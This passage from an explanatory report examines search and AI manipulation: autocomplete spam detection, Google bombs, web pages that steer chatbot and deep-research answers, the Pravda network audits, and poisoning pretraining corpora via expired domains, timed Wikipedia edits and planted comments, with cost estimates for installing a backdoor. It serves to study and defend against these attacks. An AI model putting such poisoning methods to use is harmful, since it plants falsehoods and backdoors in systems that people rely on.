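| Rarity of the words | First | 0.653 |
| Popularity of the websites in the results | Second | 0.632 |
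| Overall similarity of the typed query and the suggestion | First | 0.597 |

The three best measures all depend on search results, but checking results for every pair would have been impractical. A version of Sacabuche that did so took an average of 1.49 seconds per pair, compared with 0.016 seconds for the two-step version. At those speeds, a single process would need more than five years to check 114 million pairs with the first version and about three weeks with the second.

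Of the suggestions that the two-step system flagged, 96.23% were manipulated (its precision), and it caught 95.63% of the manipulated suggestions (its recall). The slower version had slightly higher precision, at 97.68%, and almost the same recall.

These results come from only 150 manipulated and 300 legitimate suggestions. Wang and colleagues trained the system on four-fifths of the examples, tested it on the remaining fifth and repeated this until they had tested every example. A recall of 95.63% means it missed about seven of the 150. Even if those 150 were typical of all manipulation, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 98%. They may not have been typical, because manipulation companies had chosen them to advertise their services. The first step had even fewer training examples, 100 manipulated and 150 legitimate, and the researchers selected pairs that could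 be classified without search results.

Precision in this test also doesn't reliably predict precision in use, because a third of the labelled examples were manipulated, compared with less than 1% of real suggestions. The system wrongly flagged about six of the 300 legitimate examples, or 2%, a rate that would have produced more than two million false alarms in the full collection. It flagged only 460,000 pairs in total, so its real false-alarm rate was at most about 0.4%. The researchers' 95.4% agreement in their hand check is more useful evidence. To check recall in the same way, they would have had to look for missed cases among the 113 million pairs that the first step had discarded.

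Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a promoter could avoid detection by choosing wording close to the typed query and filling the top 20 results with suitable pages, but they expect this to raise the cost of a campaign and make the suggestion less attractive. They also found clues that a search engine could look for in its own logs. For example, 1,446 manipulated suggestions consisted of a description followed by "by" and a web address, so one confirmed case could lead to others.

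### Removing suggestions and switching them off

Google said in a 2018 account of autocomplete that it might remove suggestions it judged to be spam. Its current list of policies for suggestions covers dangerous and offensive content, elections, medical claims, sensitive terms linked to named people and accusations of serious wrongdoing, but has no entry for spam or commercial promotion. The suggestion "Eastmarch plumber quillmere" would break none of these rules, although using software to plant it would break Google's separate ban on automated searches. Google may still remove such suggestions under rules it hasn't published.

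Microsoft's policy is less specific. *How Bing delivers search results*, last updated in March 2025, describes automated and manual measures to keep suggestions from leading people to harmful, offensive or misleading content. In a report on disinformation in the European Union, Microsoft (2025) listed restricting suggestions as one of the "defensive search" measures it uses when events or outside actors threaten the quality of its results.

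Both companies also accept reports from users. Hazen and colleagues say that reports usually lead to quick removal but come after the harm is done and tend to concern the most obvious cases. A shocking suggestion is more likely to prompt a complaint than an unfamiliar company's name. Search engines may also employ red teams, people who look for bad suggestions before the public finds them.

Search engines combine several kinds of filter to catch cases that nobody has reported. A block list stops known words or whole queries and keeps them blocked when other parts of the system change, but a misspelling can get past it. Templates accurately catch common forms of insult but miss unusual ones. Machine learning catches more cases but also raises more false alarms.

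These filters mainly target offensive language, and a promotional suggestion may contain none. Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020), in *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, asked people to judge suggestions alongside different typed queries. Some suggestions were a problem only after particular queries, so a filter trained on suggestions alone would miss some of them. It could easily miss a planted brand name, which looks harmless by itself.

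The most drastic defence is to show no suggestions at all. Hazen and colleagues describe an "N-strike rule", under which the engine suppresses the whole list if a certain number of the leading candidates for a typed query are problematic. If the engine removes only the problematic suggestions, other problematic ones may take their place. In 2020, neither Google nor Bing offered suggestions for "muslims are" or "catholics are".

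Broad suppression also removes useful suggestions. Hazen and colleagues give the example of "prince william trash", which is probably about waste collection in Prince William County, Virginia. According to Search Engine Journal, Google blamed one set of missing suggestions on outdated protections against suggestions about political violence, and another set, which affected searches for several past presidents, on a bug. If an engine used broad suppression on commercial queries, it would have to remove suggestions for every plumber in Eastmarch to stop one from cheating.

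### How long manipulated suggestions survived

Wang and colleagues found that manipulated suggestions lasted an average of 34 days in early 2017, which provides an outside check on the companies' claims. Bing could add a popular query within minutes, so removal was very slow by comparison.

Each day, new cases made up 3.7% of all manipulated suggestions. If the same number had disappeared each day, the average lifetime would have been about 27 days. The total was growing, so fewer must have disappeared than appeared, which fits the longer average of 34 days.

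Manipulated suggestions may have disappeared after those 34 days because contracts ended, rather than because of the defences. Providers charged by the day or month, and a suggestion may fade once the client stops paying for searches. Legitimate suggestions lasted almost twice as long, but this difference could reflect contracts ending as well as filtering.

The researchers recorded only suggestions that had already appeared, so their data excluded any campaign that Google or Bing blocked from the start. A company could stop most attempts and still have a 34-day average among those that succeeded. The figure shows that the defences were slow to deal with the manipulation they missed, at least in 2017, but not how much they missed.

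### Defusing Google bombs and paid links

Google introduced its fix for Google bombs in January 2007, more than three years after the "miserable failure" campaign began. Moulton and Carattini explained that the pranks had been a low priority because they affected unusual searches. But more and more people were assuming that the results expressed Google's opinion or that its staff had chosen them by hand. A few employees wrote an algorithm that better analyzed the links between websites. After the change, a search for a phrase used in a Google bomb typically brought up articles about the prank instead of its target.

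Moulton and Carattini did not say which patterns of links revealed a campaign. In early 2009, Matt Cutts, who worked on search spam at Google, described two algorithms in *Detecting Googlebombs*. One searched Google's whole index for new Google bombs, and the other continuously reduced the effect of those already found. Detection required so much processing that Google ran it only five or six times in 2008. A new campaign could therefore have worked for about two months before Google looked for it.

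Google's detection algorithm also missed some campaigns. Cutts said that a run in December 2007 had not flagged "failure", and the word was bringing up the White House website the following month. When "failure" brought up Barack Obama's page in January 2009, press coverage prompted Google to run the algorithm again. It caught both "failure" and "cheerful achievement", a campaign to celebrate the new president. Cutts said that Google would not have changed the results by hand if the algorithm had missed them. A reader replied that "white house failure" still led to Obama's page.

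Paid links are a greater commercial problem than pranks, because websites sell them to raise clients' rankings for valuable searches. In December 2022, Google (2022) said that SpamBrain, its AI-based spam prevention system, could detect both sites that bought links and sites that existed to pass them on. Google then cancelled the ranking credit from those links. It still allows paid links for advertising if the website labels them so that they don't affect rankings.

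According to Search Engine Land's *Bing On Search Spam Detection Techniques & Filtering*, Bing also uses link patterns between websites to detect manipulation. It looks for pages whose content differs in unnatural ways from the rest of the web. Its penalties include demoting a page. Several readers of Cutts's post worried that a competitor could get their websites penalized by creating suspicious links to them. That attack would fail if the search engine gave the links no credit instead of penalizing the website.

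The companies have published little evidence of how well these systems work. In its European report, Microsoft gave no figures for the spam it had removed, saying it could not separate spam that spreads disinformation from other kinds. Wang and colleagues' data show that old methods were still in use in 2017. Some of the spam pages behind manipulated suggestions repeated keywords or belonged to link farms, groups of websites that link to one another to raise their rankings.

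Google has since broadened its definition of spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Goes After Spam Practices vs Spam Content* (2025) reported that the policy now defined spam as techniques for manipulating rankings, rather than as web content designed to manipulate them. The current version also covers attempts to manipulate Google's AI-generated answers.

### Whether planted content is still expensive

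Sacabuche's second step relies on Wang and colleagues' assumption that planting content across many reputable websites costs more than faking searches. A promoter who could do both might make the search results for a planted suggestion look normal.

Some promoters could already get onto established websites in 2017 by hacking them. Of the hacked websites that carried promoted phrases, 39.1% were among the world's million most popular. However, these websites were connected with only a small minority of manipulated suggestions, so the assumption was reasonable for most campaigns at the time.

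Text generators have made writing much easier. Google (2024) introduced policies against three practices that it said had grown in popularity. One of them, scaled content abuse, means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, and the first example in Google's current policy is the use of generative AI tools. The policy is evidence that Google considers this a real problem, but it contains no figures for how many such pages exist or rank well.

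The other two practices exploit a reputation that another site has earned. In expired domain abuse, someone buys a web address that a trusted organisation, such as a charity, has given up, and uses it for unrelated content. In site reputation abuse, a promoter places pages on an established website to benefit from its ranking, which can work because Google generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site. A text generator can fill the pages in either case, but the promoter still has to buy the address or find a willing host.

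Mass-produced text would affect some of Sacabuche's measures more than others. A promoter could generate thousands of pages that mention a product, which would raise the number of results if the search engine indexed them. Getting the product into the top 20 results for "online backup free download" would be much harder, because the pages would have to outrank established competitors. New web pages would have no direct effect on the embeddings, which came from Wikipedia. If a search engine trained its embeddings on the open web, planted pages could cause them to associate an obscure product with a popular search.

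Google also has a policy to stop promoters from exploiting a website's reputation. If staff find a violation, they can act against the offending pages in results shown outside the European Economic Area. Within the area, Google may instead rank that part of the site separately, on its own merits. The policy doesn't treat ordinary forums and comment sections as abuse, so people can still post on many established websites for free. Google counts forum comments with promotional links as link spam, but a fluent post that recommends a product without linking to it is hard to tell from a real customer's advice.

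## Planted web pages and AI answers that search the web

A web page can change a chatbot's answers without being in its training data if the chatbot finds the page through a web search. In 2026, several widely shared accounts described such incidents as poisoned AI models or poisoned training data. In the best-known cases, the false claims almost certainly came from a search, so these incidents are closer to search manipulation than to training data poisoning.

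### An invented hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website. He ranked himself first and claimed to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that did not exist. The rest of the list mixed made-up reporters with real ones who had agreed to take part.

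Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, as Germain recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above its search results copied the page almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, perhaps because it treated the page as unreliable or because its search had not found the page yet.

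Developers normally stop collecting text months before they release a model, so a page published the day before could not have been in the training corpus, although the security writer Bruce Schneier introduced the story as an example of poisoned training data in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Schneier also quotes Germain's account of editing the page. Some chatbots had noted that the article might be a joke, so Germain added that it was "not satire", and for a while they seemed to treat it more seriously. That response also points away from training data, because editing a page can't change the weights of a finished model.

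Less than four hours after Schneier's blog post went up, a reader pasted in an answer that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had given about hot-dog-eating journalists. The answer listed Schneier's blog among the places that had covered the stunt.

As with Google bombs, an obscure phrase was easy to capture but harder once someone else had captured it. Germain's subject had no competition, and Gizmodo noted that Google's data showed practically no searches for it. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, a chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain thought this was because the BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated the original ranking, though the BBC article said it was false.

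The answers soon changed. Gizmodo got a Google AI Overview stating that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT's answer called the claim misleading or humorous and linked to Germain's article, so the page was still online. The companies may have intervened, or their searches may have started to find coverage of the hoax. Either way, a false claim that depends on retrieval can disappear from answers without anyone retraining a model.

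Businesses use the method for profit. Germain found AI answers that repeated a cannabis company's claim that its gummies had no side effects, and others that took recommendations for hair transplant clinics from the clinics' own press releases. Google treats this as search spam. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google said its policy's wording on AI answers clarified rules it already enforced.

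### A Reddit joke becomes a news answer

Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group created in January 2026, post absurd claims for AI companies to collect, aiming to influence AI training. One of their favourites was that JD Vance, the US vice president, had died of rabies. The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reported that the group had 45,000 subscribers.

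A website called WKNA49 then published a version of the story as news, saying that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. Later that month, people found that Search Assist, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary, was giving Trump's death as a reported fact. According to the AI Incident Database's *Search engines*, a list of reported failures in search products, the summary also repeated invented details about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. It cited WKNA49 and an ABC News report, but the ABC report was about an Ohio man's death from rabies and did not mention Trump.

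The summary gave a date of death from an article less than three weeks old and linked to that article, which suggests retrieval. The group's many Reddit posts may have mattered less than one page that looked like a news report, since the summary cited the page and not the posts. It is unclear whether the people behind WKNA49 believed the story or knew it was a joke.

Several accounts did not make clear whether the false story reached DuckDuckGo's answer through training data or a web search. An AI-generated note in OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributed the answer to "poisoned training or input data", which covers both. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, used the incident to illustrate how such groups poison language models. The group's posts may yet enter a training corpus, but DuckDuckGo's answer is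 not evidence that they have.

### Thirteen words on a page that anyone can edit

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested the same weakness under controlled conditions at Cornell Tech. They studied deep-research agents, which break a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. An outsider can't predict the exact searches, but the researchers found that searches on one topic often lead to the same few pages.

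Researchers put 176 questions to three open-source agents on 11 topics, including brunch in Detroit, antivirus software and how to cancel an internet contract. Sites where the public can post, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17–23% of the pages the agents retrieved. One YouTube video came up for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the publicly editable page that had come up most often and wrote about 13 words promoting a fictional business or product. Their software intercepted the agent's search results and, whenever that page appeared, added the words to its snippet, the extract of about 25 words that a search engine shows with each result. They posted nothing online. In one run, they added a recommendation for Sol Azteca, a fictional restaurant, to the snippet for a Reddit thread about food in Austin. The agent's report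 listed Sol Azteca alongside real restaurants and called it highly recommended.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the planted text | Share of those runs that named the product | Share of all runs that named the product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

If $E$ means that the agent retrieved the planted text and $M$ means that the report named the product, the last column is the product of the other two:

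$$P(M) = P(E) \times P(M \mid E)$$

No report named the product unless the agent had retrieved the planted text. According to the study's abstract, 38–51% of reports cited the attacker's text, but in the detailed results that range appears in the third column of the table. Only 22–37% of all reports named the product.

The experiment isolates the effect of retrieval because OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote every report, its weights did not change, and the products were fictional. Thirteen words can have such a large effect because they are half as long as the snippet they are added to, and the agent reads only a limited number of snippets.

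Planted text still had an effect when it was a small part of a longer page. In another test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, which were typically 1,000 words long. The planted text made up at most 4% of everything the agents retrieved, yet 30–53% of the reports from those runs named the product.

The results varied widely by topic. None of the agents retrieved the chosen page for questions about weight-loss supplements, where few public posts came up repeatedly. When STORM retrieved the planted text, it always recommended a fictional roadside assistance company but never a fictional cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model gave less weight to claims about an unknown currency.

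Some conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers chose their target pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider could not see for a commercial product. They also assumed that the search engine would include the new words in the snippet, and that moderators would not remove them first. But they made the attack harder by putting the longer text at the end of each thread, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

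Commercial products may also behave differently from these agents, which ran on a small model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues did not attack any commercial product, because that would have meant planting false text on the live web. They did find that sites with public posts accounted for 12.1% of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% (three of 748) in reports by OpenAI's equivalent.

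After a draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit groups about medical supplements said that promoters were already trying this in their groups. The researchers then planted a recommendation for a nonexistent compound and asked Co-STORM 460 questions from such groups. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 99 of the questions and mentioned the compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total.

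Blocking every site with public posts stopped the attack on the agents and lowered Co-STORM's average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But Zhang and colleagues think the score doesn't capture much of what readers lose when an agent ignores other people's experiences. Filtering out text with high perplexity would have favored the planted text, because it was more predictable than genuine posts.

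### How to tell retrieval from training

Outside a laboratory, an investigator usually sees only the answer and has to work out where the claim came from. A very fast effect, like the one Germain saw, rules out training, but a slow one could come from either training or search, because a page may take months to rank well enough for a chatbot to find it.

Switching off web search is a more direct test. The chatbot can then use only its weights and its input, such as the question. Suppose Quillmere, the fictional plumbing firm from earlier sections, has planted pages about an award it never won. If a chatbot mentions the award with search on but never with search off, it probably got the claim from a search.

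If a model still makes the claim with search off, the claim may have come from training, but the investigator also has to rule out guesswork. Asked "Why did Quillmere win the award?", a model may go along with the premise without having learned anything about it. It is better to ask many times which plumbers in Eastmarch have won awards. The investigator can then ask an older model, whose training ended before the pages appeared, the same question. If only the newer model names Quillmere, training on the pages or on copies of them is a likely explanation.

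Removing the page can also help show whether a claim came from search or training. A claim that depends on retrieval should disappear once the search engine stops returning the page, while a model that learned it in training would keep repeating it. This test is less reliable when other pages repeat the claim. If Germain deleted the original hot-dog article today, a chatbot could still find the ranking in dozens of reports about the hoax. Editing one distinctive detail on the page can be more revealing, because a change that soon appears in the answers must have come from the live page.

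A citation is useful evidence but weaker than these tests. Germain found that AI answers sometimes link to pages that don't contain the information they are cited for. A chatbot can also use a page without citing it.

### The Pravda network

The timing settled the question in the hot-dog and rabies cases, but the question is much harder to answer for the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that has been publishing since April 2022. The sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, in dozens of languages. The French government agency Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

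Hardly anyone reads the sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested in February 2025 that the sites were an attempt to influence chatbots instead of persuading individuals. The non-profit called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

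The figure of 3.6 million articles a year also comes from the American Sunlight Project, which found that the network published an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours and scaled that up to a year. It considered the result an underestimate because its sample left out some of the most active sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, gave the figure as the number of articles in 2024 and wrote that this material was now part of the output of Western AI systems. However, the figure covers only articles published, not how many of them were retrieved by chatbots or used to train models.

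NewsGuard measured the effect on chatbots in an audit published in March 2025, which the AI Incident Database's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reproduces in full. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one intended to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

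Some of the false answers clearly came from web searches. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before the audit came out. Viginum had also found that the network used search engine optimisation to make its pages more visible.

But only 56 of the 450 answers linked to Pravda articles that contained false claims, and some of those 56 were debunking the claim. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so at least 95 of them did so without linking to the network. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which accounts for some of the 95. In the rest, the chatbot may have found the claim on another website, accepted the premise of the question, followed an instruction to write propaganda or learned the claim in training, but the audit can't show which.

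Later accounts often focused on training data. Meduza (2025) reported the audit under a headline about flooded training data, although its article quoted NewsGuard's phrase "retrieved data". In *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* (2025), the Alliance for Securing Democracy said that Pravda's content had been incorporated into the training data of major chatbots. NewsGuard's report contributed to the confusion because it began with retrieval but later explained grooming as saturating training data. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the report, has since described grooming in terms of what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize".

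### Why another audit found 5%

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a similar test on 22 April 2025 and got very different results (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, with four separate sessions for each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

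| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Wording of questions | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral, with a yes or no required |
| Counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers with Pravda links | 12% | 8% |

The rates at which chatbots repeated false claims differ almost sevenfold between the audits, but the rates at which they linked to Pravda differ much less. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what the chatbots did with a claim, rather than how often Pravda pages reached them.

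The wording of the prompts could explain much of the gap. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for its three kinds of prompt. If its neutral questions had also produced false answers 5% of the time, the other two kinds would have had to produce them about 48% of the time to reach the overall figure. That is plausible, since six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise of the question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had never banned Trump's social network, which was not available in the country.

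But four of the ten chatbots also repeated the effigy story in response to a neutral question from NewsGuard. This may be partly because the story was only a couple of weeks old when NewsGuard published its audit. By late April, chatbots could find articles debunking it, including NewsGuard's own. In November 2025, a small test described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot called both the effigy and Truth Social stories false and linked to fact-checks.

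Differences in scoring probably mattered less. Among the answers that linked to Pravda without supporting its claim, Alyukov and colleagues found ten that said reports conflicted and ten that called the claim unverified. NewsGuard might have counted some of these as failures, but adding all 20 would raise the rate only from 5% to about 10%, still far below a third. Answers without Pravda links may have included similar ones, but the study did not break those down in this way.

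Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not releasing all its prompts and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. Both criticisms are fair if the aim is to estimate what ordinary users see. But the yes-or-no questions Alyukov and colleagues asked are not typical of ordinary use either, and 13 questions are too few to represent everything the network publishes.

### Gaps in the record or deliberate flooding

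Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 links appeared in answers to five questions about narrow claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions that news organisations had covered well, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, led to none. Copilot produced 28 of the links, and it linked to Pravda in all eight sessions for three of the questions.

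They argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions. That doesn't follow if the links came from searches, because someone who floods the web with pages will have the most success where few other pages compete, just as a manipulator of autocomplete suggestions does best with rare queries. A data void explains why a Pravda page reached the top of the results, but the page was there only because the network had published it.

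Alyukov and colleagues would expect a network that was trying to exploit data voids to concentrate on obscure topics, but Pravda republishes almost everything from its sources, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a reasonable argument against careful targeting, but a weaker one against a strategy of publishing everything and seeing what gets picked up, which takes little effort when software does the copying. Lawfare describes how false stories can fill a data void after enough fringe websites have repeated them.

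### What the audits leave open about training

Neither audit switched off web search. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, because that is how most people use them. Retrieval of Pravda pages may not fully explain their results. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so, and Gemini, which gave 14 of the 21, never linked to Pravda.

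Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them on other websites or guessed. Its answers to the same question varied more than the other chatbots' answers did, which is consistent with guessing. The researchers considered invented answers a less likely explanation overall, partly because several chatbots made the same mistakes and none made up web addresses.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing models directly. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) questioned four openly available models about ten Russian narratives on the war in Ukraine. The models were Google's Gemma 3 and three versions of it that other developers had trained further for Ukrainian or Russian speakers. The language of the question and the format of the prompt strongly affected the models' answers. One of the Ukrainian-oriented models was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when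 questioned in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly.

Those answers reflect the models' training, but they aren't evidence that anyone planted the text the models learned from. Russian narratives appear in newspapers, speeches and ordinary conversations as well as on Pravda sites. To blame the network, a researcher would need to find its articles in the training data, or show that a model trained without them answered differently.

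DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's sites in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. A developer who blocked every Pravda address when building a training corpus could still collect the network's claims from a Wikipedia article that cited one of the sites.

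## How planted text reaches a pretraining corpus

Text on a web page can affect pretraining only if a crawler copies the page and the text survives curation. Most poisoning experiments skip both steps because the researchers put the poisoned documents into the corpus themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gave the first practical demonstration that an outsider could get material into well-known datasets. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) then estimated how likely comments on ordinary websites are to end up in a pretraining corpus.

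### Buying expired web addresses

Carlini and colleagues began with datasets of captioned pictures, which developers use to train models that connect images with text. One of them, LAION-400M, covers about 408 million pictures. Storage costs and copyright make it hard to distribute that many files, so the publishers released a list of captions and web addresses instead. Anyone who wants the dataset has to download the pictures from the original websites.

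As in expired domain abuse, an attacker can buy a domain that its owner has let lapse and serve a different picture from an address on the dataset's list. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture with the old caption.

In 2022, 0.71% of the pictures in LAION-400M came from expired domains. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year by first buying the domains with the most pictures per dollar. The same amount would have bought a similar share of COYO-700M, a newer dataset.

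To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests for a year without serving any pictures. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten words, they chose 1,000 pictures with that word in the caption and replaced them with one unrelated picture. An image model trained on the altered dataset mislabeled the unrelated picture for six of the ten words. A thousand pictures is only 0.00025% of the dataset, but an attacker needs pictures with suitable captions, so the researchers assumed a budget of $1,000 instead of $60.

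They also looked for signs that someone had already done this by searching two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement.

Language model developers mostly avoid this weakness because they work from stored copies of web text. Someone who buys an expired domain today can't change what Common Crawl copied from it last year, but can publish new text on the domain for the next crawl.

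### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The second attack targets stored copies. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and publishes regular snapshots for people who want all its text. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but they can't remove it from a snapshot.

When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia's snapshot system, it copied the English edition twice a month, taking articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. They could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. Without making any edits themselves, they combined these predictions with 18 months of records of how quickly editors reversed changes, and estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

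The 6.5% estimate is cautious about timing. The researchers knew only roughly when the system had copied each article, so they counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the earliest possible copying time and was still there at the latest. But they ignored the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on someone making thousands of bad edits, so they did not expect a real attack to reach 6.5%.

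Of 35 non-English Wikipedia editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median poisoning rate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing of the copy is more predictable. Multilingual datasets also often depend more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

This route accounts for only a small part of the text in a modern English corpus. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 corpus. That text dated from no later than March 2023, so a later malicious edit could not have entered by this route.

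### What has changed since

Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers of all ten picture datasets, and six now publish a cryptographic hash of each picture. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the code. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download program. With this option, the program recomputes each picture's hash and discards any picture whose hash doesn't match the published one.

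This check stops the expired-domain attack, but it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million pictures originally in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Many users would rather have the larger dataset, so LAION-400M's publishers made the check optional. Three large datasets published after the researchers first released their findings had no hashes.

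"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" suggests copying Wikipedia articles into each snapshot in random order, or holding the snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. The paper estimates that editors reverse about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would remove most of what a well-timed attacker could plant.

Wikipedia's snapshots have changed since then, but apparently for other reasons. The Wikimedia Foundation introduced a new set of files, which it described as more stable, and ended the mid-month snapshots (*Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The new files come from a stored table of Wikipedia's content (*Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*), so the old predictions of when the system would reach each article may not apply to them. However, the foundation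 still uses the old system to produce a file of current articles, so it may not have closed the gap that Carlini and colleagues found.

### Getting into the crawl

Most of a pretraining corpus comes from the wider web, where a crawler must first visit the page that contains the planted text. Common Crawl can't copy everything. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) explains that Common Crawl's crawler chooses pages mainly by harmonic centrality, which is higher for websites that can be reached from many others in a few clicks.

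The quality of a website's text has almost no influence on how much of the site Common Crawl fetches. Across 5.7 million websites, Ostendorff found hardly any correlation between the share of a site's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched and the share of fetched pages that a quality filter would keep. Developers filter for quality later, during curation.

Someone who plants text on a new website has to attract links before the crawler is likely to collect much of the site. A comment added to an established page benefits from the links that page already has. Promoters gain a similar advantage when they place pages on reputable websites to improve their search rankings.

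### From a comment box to a corpus

Graf and colleagues broke the inclusion probability of a planted comment into three parts:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

The first term is the chance that a crawled page lets outsiders add text. The second is the chance that the added text remains after software extracts the words from the page, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the filters. Each term covers only the pages that passed the previous step.

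For the first term, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them.

The researchers posted nothing on real websites. To estimate the second term, they replaced the comments in stored copies of web pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then extracted the text with Resiliparse, the program used for Olmo 3, which strips out menus and other clutter. The planted text survived 71.9% of the time. They also installed WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, on their own computers. With its default settings, it accepted their comments without an account, and the comments appeared in the extracted text.

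The third term covers three filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline. Simple rules on things like length and repetition passed 28.8% of pages, and the English filter passed 40.4% of those that remained. The quality filter, which compares each page's score with a threshold for its topic, passed 47.1% of the pages that reached it. Multiplying the three rates gives 5.5%.

The table shows what would happen to 10,000 randomly chosen crawled pages if someone tried to plant a comment on each of them.

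| Step | Share that pass | Pages left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 340 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 244 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 70 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 28 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 13 |

The overall inclusion probability is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction, but the separate stages multiply to the lower figure.

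### How many comments that would take

In experiments covered in the next section, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor. To get that many into the corpus at an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try

$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ pages.}$$

Most of those attempts would end immediately, because 96.6% of the pages have no comments. The number of comments the attacker would actually have to post is much smaller:

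$$\frac{250}{0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 6{,}300$$

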